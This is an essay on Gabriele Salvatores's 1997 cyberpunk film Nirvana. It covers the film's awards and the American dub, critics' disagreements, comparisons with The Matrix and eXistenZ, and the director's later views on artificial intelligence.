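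The Cannes festival showed the film out of competition in May 1997. Film Movement, the film's American distributor, still includes Cannes in its list of honours, which mixes wins with nominations. *Nirvana* won the David di Donatello, Italy's main film award, for best sound. The list's "11 including Best Film, Director, Actor" must be nominations, because Francesco Rosi's *The Truce* won best film and best director that year. Three Golden Ciaks, awarded by the film magazine *Ciak*, appear to be wins, for production design, supporting actor and supporting actress. The best-film entry for Fantasporto, a fantasy festival in Porto, Portugal, is probably another nomination, since the American film *Retroactive* took the main prize there in 1998.

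### The American version

Dimension Films, Miramax's label for horror and science fiction, bought the American rights in March 1997 and had the film dubbed into English for release in early 1998. The dub replaced the film's prize-winning sound.

Miramax seems to have shortened the film as well, but it is hard to establish by how much. One IMDb user, the only source for this figure, says twenty minutes are missing from the Miramax disc and calls it a hack job. The original runs for 111 to 113 minutes. Rotten Tomatoes dates the disc to March 2005 and lists its running time as 111 minutes, which contradicts a cut of that size, though the site may have copied the length of the Italian film. The IMDb reviewer thought the film felt incomplete before learning of any cuts, which is some evidence that scenes were missing.

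There is better evidence about the dubbing, because one critic reviewed both versions. Cyberpunk Review's writer first saw the American disc and compared its dubbing to that of an average Japanese cartoon. He suspected he would like the film much more in Italian, so he bought an imported copy for about thirty dollars and revised his review in April 2006. He wrote that the story had always held up reasonably well, but that the dubbed version had lacked any connection to the actors. He kept the dubbed version's rating at six stars and told readers to get the Italian one.

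He had predicted this result before he bought the imported disc, which may have biased him, and if the disc also had the missing scenes, they could explain part of his reaction. But he didn't understand Italian, so he must have been responding to the tone of the voices rather than the dialogue. Tone matters for Solo because the film gives no argument that he can feel and relies on Abatantuono's performance to make viewers believe it.

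The critic thought Solo was almost the only character who mostly worked in the dub. One of his readers disagreed and hadn't minded the dubbing much until Solo spoke. Another reader, who had seen the film in Italian, couldn't believe in Solo as a program there either, after watching Abatantuono in so many films and television series. An Italian reader regretted that the dub loses the dialect and southern accent that make Rubini's Joystick funny. Lambert came off best because he dubbed himself.

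Still, the version that spread abroad was often the English one. According to the same readers, a Polish computer magazine gave it away on disc. In July 2007 one of them put a copy online and reported that visitors had downloaded 130 gigabytes in a day. That is about 190 copies at 700 megabytes each, a common size for a pirated film at the time. In 2011 somebody calling himself "jimi" commented that he was alive, that Solo was with him and that he hadn't deleted Solo.

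### What the critics disagree about

Critics disagree most sharply about whether the film has any ideas of its own. Travis Mackenzie Hoover, reviewing the dubbed disc in 2005 for the Canadian magazine Exclaim!, called it a rip-off of *Blade Runner* and William Gibson that had arrived as the cyberpunk craze was ending. Moria's critic also noticed the debt to *Blade Runner*, but gave the film four stars and ranked it among the most striking and intelligent cyberpunk films made up to then, despite the flat dubbing. The critic had expected another cheap Lambert vehicle and enjoyed the small inventions in the background. In one, a wanted man stays in dream sleep to hide from the authorities, who have put a chip in his head to detect his thoughts.

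Guido Vitiello suggests a way to judge this in an essay published in the same issue of Civiltà delle Macchine as the interview with Salvatores. He imagines a patent office where writers queue to claim the inventions they thought of first. The queue for machines that record one person's experience and play it back to another is long. Arthur C. Clarke described one in a 1954 story. Primo Levi followed in 1966 with the Torec, a helmet that delivers a complete recorded experience directly to the nerves. Kathryn Bigelow's film *Strange Days*, about people who trade in such recordings, came out in 1995, two years before *Nirvana*.

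Lisa's chip is not an original idea, but Solo's request to be deleted has a stronger claim to originality. The machines Vitiello lists serve whoever puts on the helmet, and nobody considers the recording's wishes. The dead hacker in *Neuromancer* also asks to be erased, but he is a minor character. Salvatores built a whole film around the request, which is original enough to make "rip-off" unfair, even if Hoover is right about the neon.

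How enjoyable the film is depends partly on taste. Alan Jones of Radio Times gave it four stars out of five and found it intellectually engaging and enjoyable as pulp. Margaret Pomeranz, of the Australian broadcaster SBS, gave it two and thought it too serious. The blogger behind 100 Films falls somewhere in between, and sees it as an earnest European film with enough thriller and cyberpunk style to appeal to other viewers. A viewer who can't hear Joystick's accent misses some of the jokes, though the one about the laughing fuel pump doesn't depend on language.

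The complaint about structure is harder to answer. Film Connoisseur divides the film into two stories, Jimi getting over a break-up and his attempt to delete the game, and likes the scenes in which Solo raises questions about existence. Hoover dismisses the scenes about Lisa as pointless digressions. David Trask, who reviewed the film for The American in 2004, thought the premise lost momentum and the director resorted to gunfights, but found Solo a pleasure to watch. A Rotten Tomatoes user in 2012 called the film an awkward mishmash, but thought it handled the conversations with a sentient program decently.

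These viewers describe much the same problem, which is that the film spends most of its time with Jimi even though Solo is its best idea. In Lisa's defence, Jimi would never get out of the data bank without her chip. But that only makes her necessary to the robbery, which is in the film only because Salvatores needed Solo's request to be difficult to fulfil.

### Solo in the reviews

Hardly any of this argument is about whether Solo suffers. At least three reviewers briefly mention what he goes through. Cyberpunk Review says that he feels trapped in a nightmare and that Jimi feels bad for him. Trask describes him as doomed to repeat the game for eternity, and Paul F notes that he remembers the pain of being killed. Moria's critic reports that Solo begs for deletion, then turns to the sets and gadgets. Hoover writes that Jimi has to end the weary hero's "life", putting the word in quotation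 marks, and says nothing else on the subject.

This could count in the film's favour. Hoover dislikes almost everything about *Nirvana*, but he doesn't object that a program couldn't suffer or that Jimi is risking his life for nothing. Viewers seem to accept Solo's pain as easily as Salvatores hoped they would. They also accept ghosts and talking animals, though, so their acceptance is better evidence about how people watch films than about simulated minds. It may also explain the critics' silence, since few critics discuss something they have already accepted for the length of the story.

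### *The Matrix* and *eXistenZ*

Comparisons with *The Matrix* began as soon as that film came out. The packaging of the American disc billed the film as *Tron* meets *Blade Runner* meets *Matrix*, which Cyberpunk Review calls cheesy and inaccurate. Trask recommends *Nirvana*, despite its flaws, as a "pre-Matrix ride". Vitiello writes that it anticipated, and almost prefigured, both *The Matrix* and David Cronenberg's *eXistenZ*.

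Vitiello is right that *Nirvana* came first, since the other two films followed in the spring of 1999, but he doesn't claim that it influenced them. A draft of the *Matrix* screenplay that circulates online is dated April 1996, nine months before *Nirvana* reached cinemas. Most of what the two films share had already appeared in Dick's and Gibson's fiction, so the films could resemble each other without either influencing the other.

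The plots also differ. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, learns that his world is a simulation, but he has a body outside it and can escape by waking up there. Solo has no other body, so when he makes the same discovery he also learns that he can't leave, and he asks to be deleted instead of joining a rebellion as Neo does.

*Nirvana* and *The Matrix* are most alike in how they treat people who would rather not know the truth. In *Nirvana*, Solo makes Maria open her wardrobe and push the clothes aside, revealing the circuits that make up their world. She asks why he is doing this to her. In *The Matrix*, a rebel named Cypher is so tired of reality that he betrays his friends in exchange for a comfortable life back in the simulation, with no memory of having left. Cypher's wish could be granted, but Maria never asked for the truth, and Solo has nothing to offer her in place of her illusion.

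*eXistenZ* is closer to *Nirvana*, since it is about a game designer and ends with the characters unsure whether they are still playing. Hoover recommends renting it instead for a real exploration of the ethics of gaming. That is good advice for someone who wants to know what games do to their players. Cronenberg's players find themselves carrying out violence that the plot seems to require, and they meet characters who stall in a loop until somebody says the right line. But nobody in the film considers whether being stuck in that loop might be unpleasant. *Nirvana* is a much better film for someone interested in what a designer owes to a character.

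### Scholars, a festival and a restoration

Hoover also accuses the film of using people who aren't white as a sign of decadence, an objection that deserves more attention than he gave it. Simone Brioni and Daniele Comberiati's *Italian Science Fiction* (2019) examines the related question of how the genre's Italian writers and directors have represented migrants, colonised peoples and other outsiders since unification. Orsitto and Tabanelli concentrate more on Solo's freedom and the film's resemblance to a game.

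*Nirvana* is an awkward case for the kind of question Brioni and Comberiati ask. Its Western hero, Jimi, passes through the poor districts mainly to collect what he needs for the break-in. Salvatores asks viewers to care about Solo, whom everyone else takes for part of the scenery, but he uses the residents of Bombay City as scenery. Naima proposes giving them the company's money, but Jimi learns far less about what they want than about what Solo wants.

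Italian institutions have treated the film as a curiosity worth keeping. The Torino Film Festival screened it in 2016, in collaboration with the national film archive, in a section called "Things to Come". The programme describes it as a UFO and a brave film that is "still an oddity for Italian cinema", 19 years after its $10 million success. Salvatores didn't return to cyberpunk, although he later made two films about a boy who can turn invisible.

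Film Movement now offers *Nirvana* in a new 4K restoration, about four thousand pixels wide. Its publicity quotes Rooney's praise but leaves out his complaint about the story. The sharper picture improves the film's look, which most critics already liked. The Italian voices would make a bigger difference to viewers who know only the Miramax disc.

### Salvatores on artificial intelligence

In 2023 Salvatores told Civiltà delle Macchine that he would make *Nirvana* again and that he preferred it to *Mediterraneo*, though he considered *Mediterraneo* more polished and more immediately appealing. He had been among the first directors to shoot a whole film digitally and to edit on a computer, but he was growing more critical of technology. He considered artificial intelligence an extraordinary tool that people should use with caution. He said human intelligence had to come first, or machines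 might end up governing us.

Salvatores's example was new software that alters an actor's lips so that he appears to speak another language. It could make conventional dubbing unnecessary, but he worried about how people might use it in politics. Cyberpunk Review's criticism of the dubbing in *Nirvana* was about the voices, which matching the lips would not have fixed.

Salvatores said that he already had doubts about technology in 1997, and he cited Solo as proof. He described Solo as an avatar who wants to disappear along with his game, which expresses unease about a virtual world where everything repeats forever. This makes Solo a symbol of the director's feelings about technology. Solo can also be a suffering person, but the two roles call for different endings. Erasing the game is a fitting end to a warning about virtual life, but someone in pain might prefer a better life to being erased.

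In 2022–23, more than a hundred students on a course at Sapienza University in Rome retold the film through podcasts, social media and a small metaverse, a shared virtual world that people enter as avatars. Salvatores says that they weren't born when he made *Nirvana* and had never seen it, and he thinks this left them freer. In their version, Solo leaves the game and discovers that he doesn't have to repeat the same actions, because he can change where he goes and whom he deals with. Salvatores, who entered the metaverse and met his own characters there, called this a glimmer of hope.

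Salvatores was approving a way out that nobody in his film considers. It was easy for the students, who didn't have to rob Okosama Starr or meet a Christmas deadline and could simply decide that Solo was free. Even so, their version makes deletion look more like a choice by Salvatores and his co-writers than the only answer to Solo's problem.

Two Italian newspapers returned to the subject in July 2026 with versions of the same article. Il Mattino's *Gabriele Salvatores* begins by saying that Salvatores had imagined artificial intelligences as gentle, polite and melancholy beings with Abatantuono's big eyes. The wording is the journalist's, but it suits the film, since Solo doesn't want to govern anybody and frightens only the people who want to sell him.

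Il Messaggero's *Gabriele Salvatores* summarizes the director's present view that machines are technique, however extraordinary, while human beings surprise. Solo doesn't fit this description of machines, because he keeps doing things that Jimi never designed him to do. If Salvatores means that real machines will never do such things, he is ruling out the situation he once asked audiences to take seriously. But he may only mean that he hasn't yet encountered a machine like Solo.

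Salvatores is happy to use artificial intelligence as a tool in the meantime. Zazoom's *Salvatores* (2026), a summary of a la Repubblica article from September, reports that he has already worked with it and will use it to make the actors younger and older in his next film, *La variante di Lüneburg*. He added that he would never give up actors, wood and nails. Marrone's *"La variante di Lüneburg", al via le riprese del noir* reports that shooting had begun in Trieste by November, with Toni Servillo and Eduardo Scarpetta in the cast. The film is based on Paolo Maurensig's novel about two chess players who meet in a Nazi concentration camp and play for other prisoners' lives.
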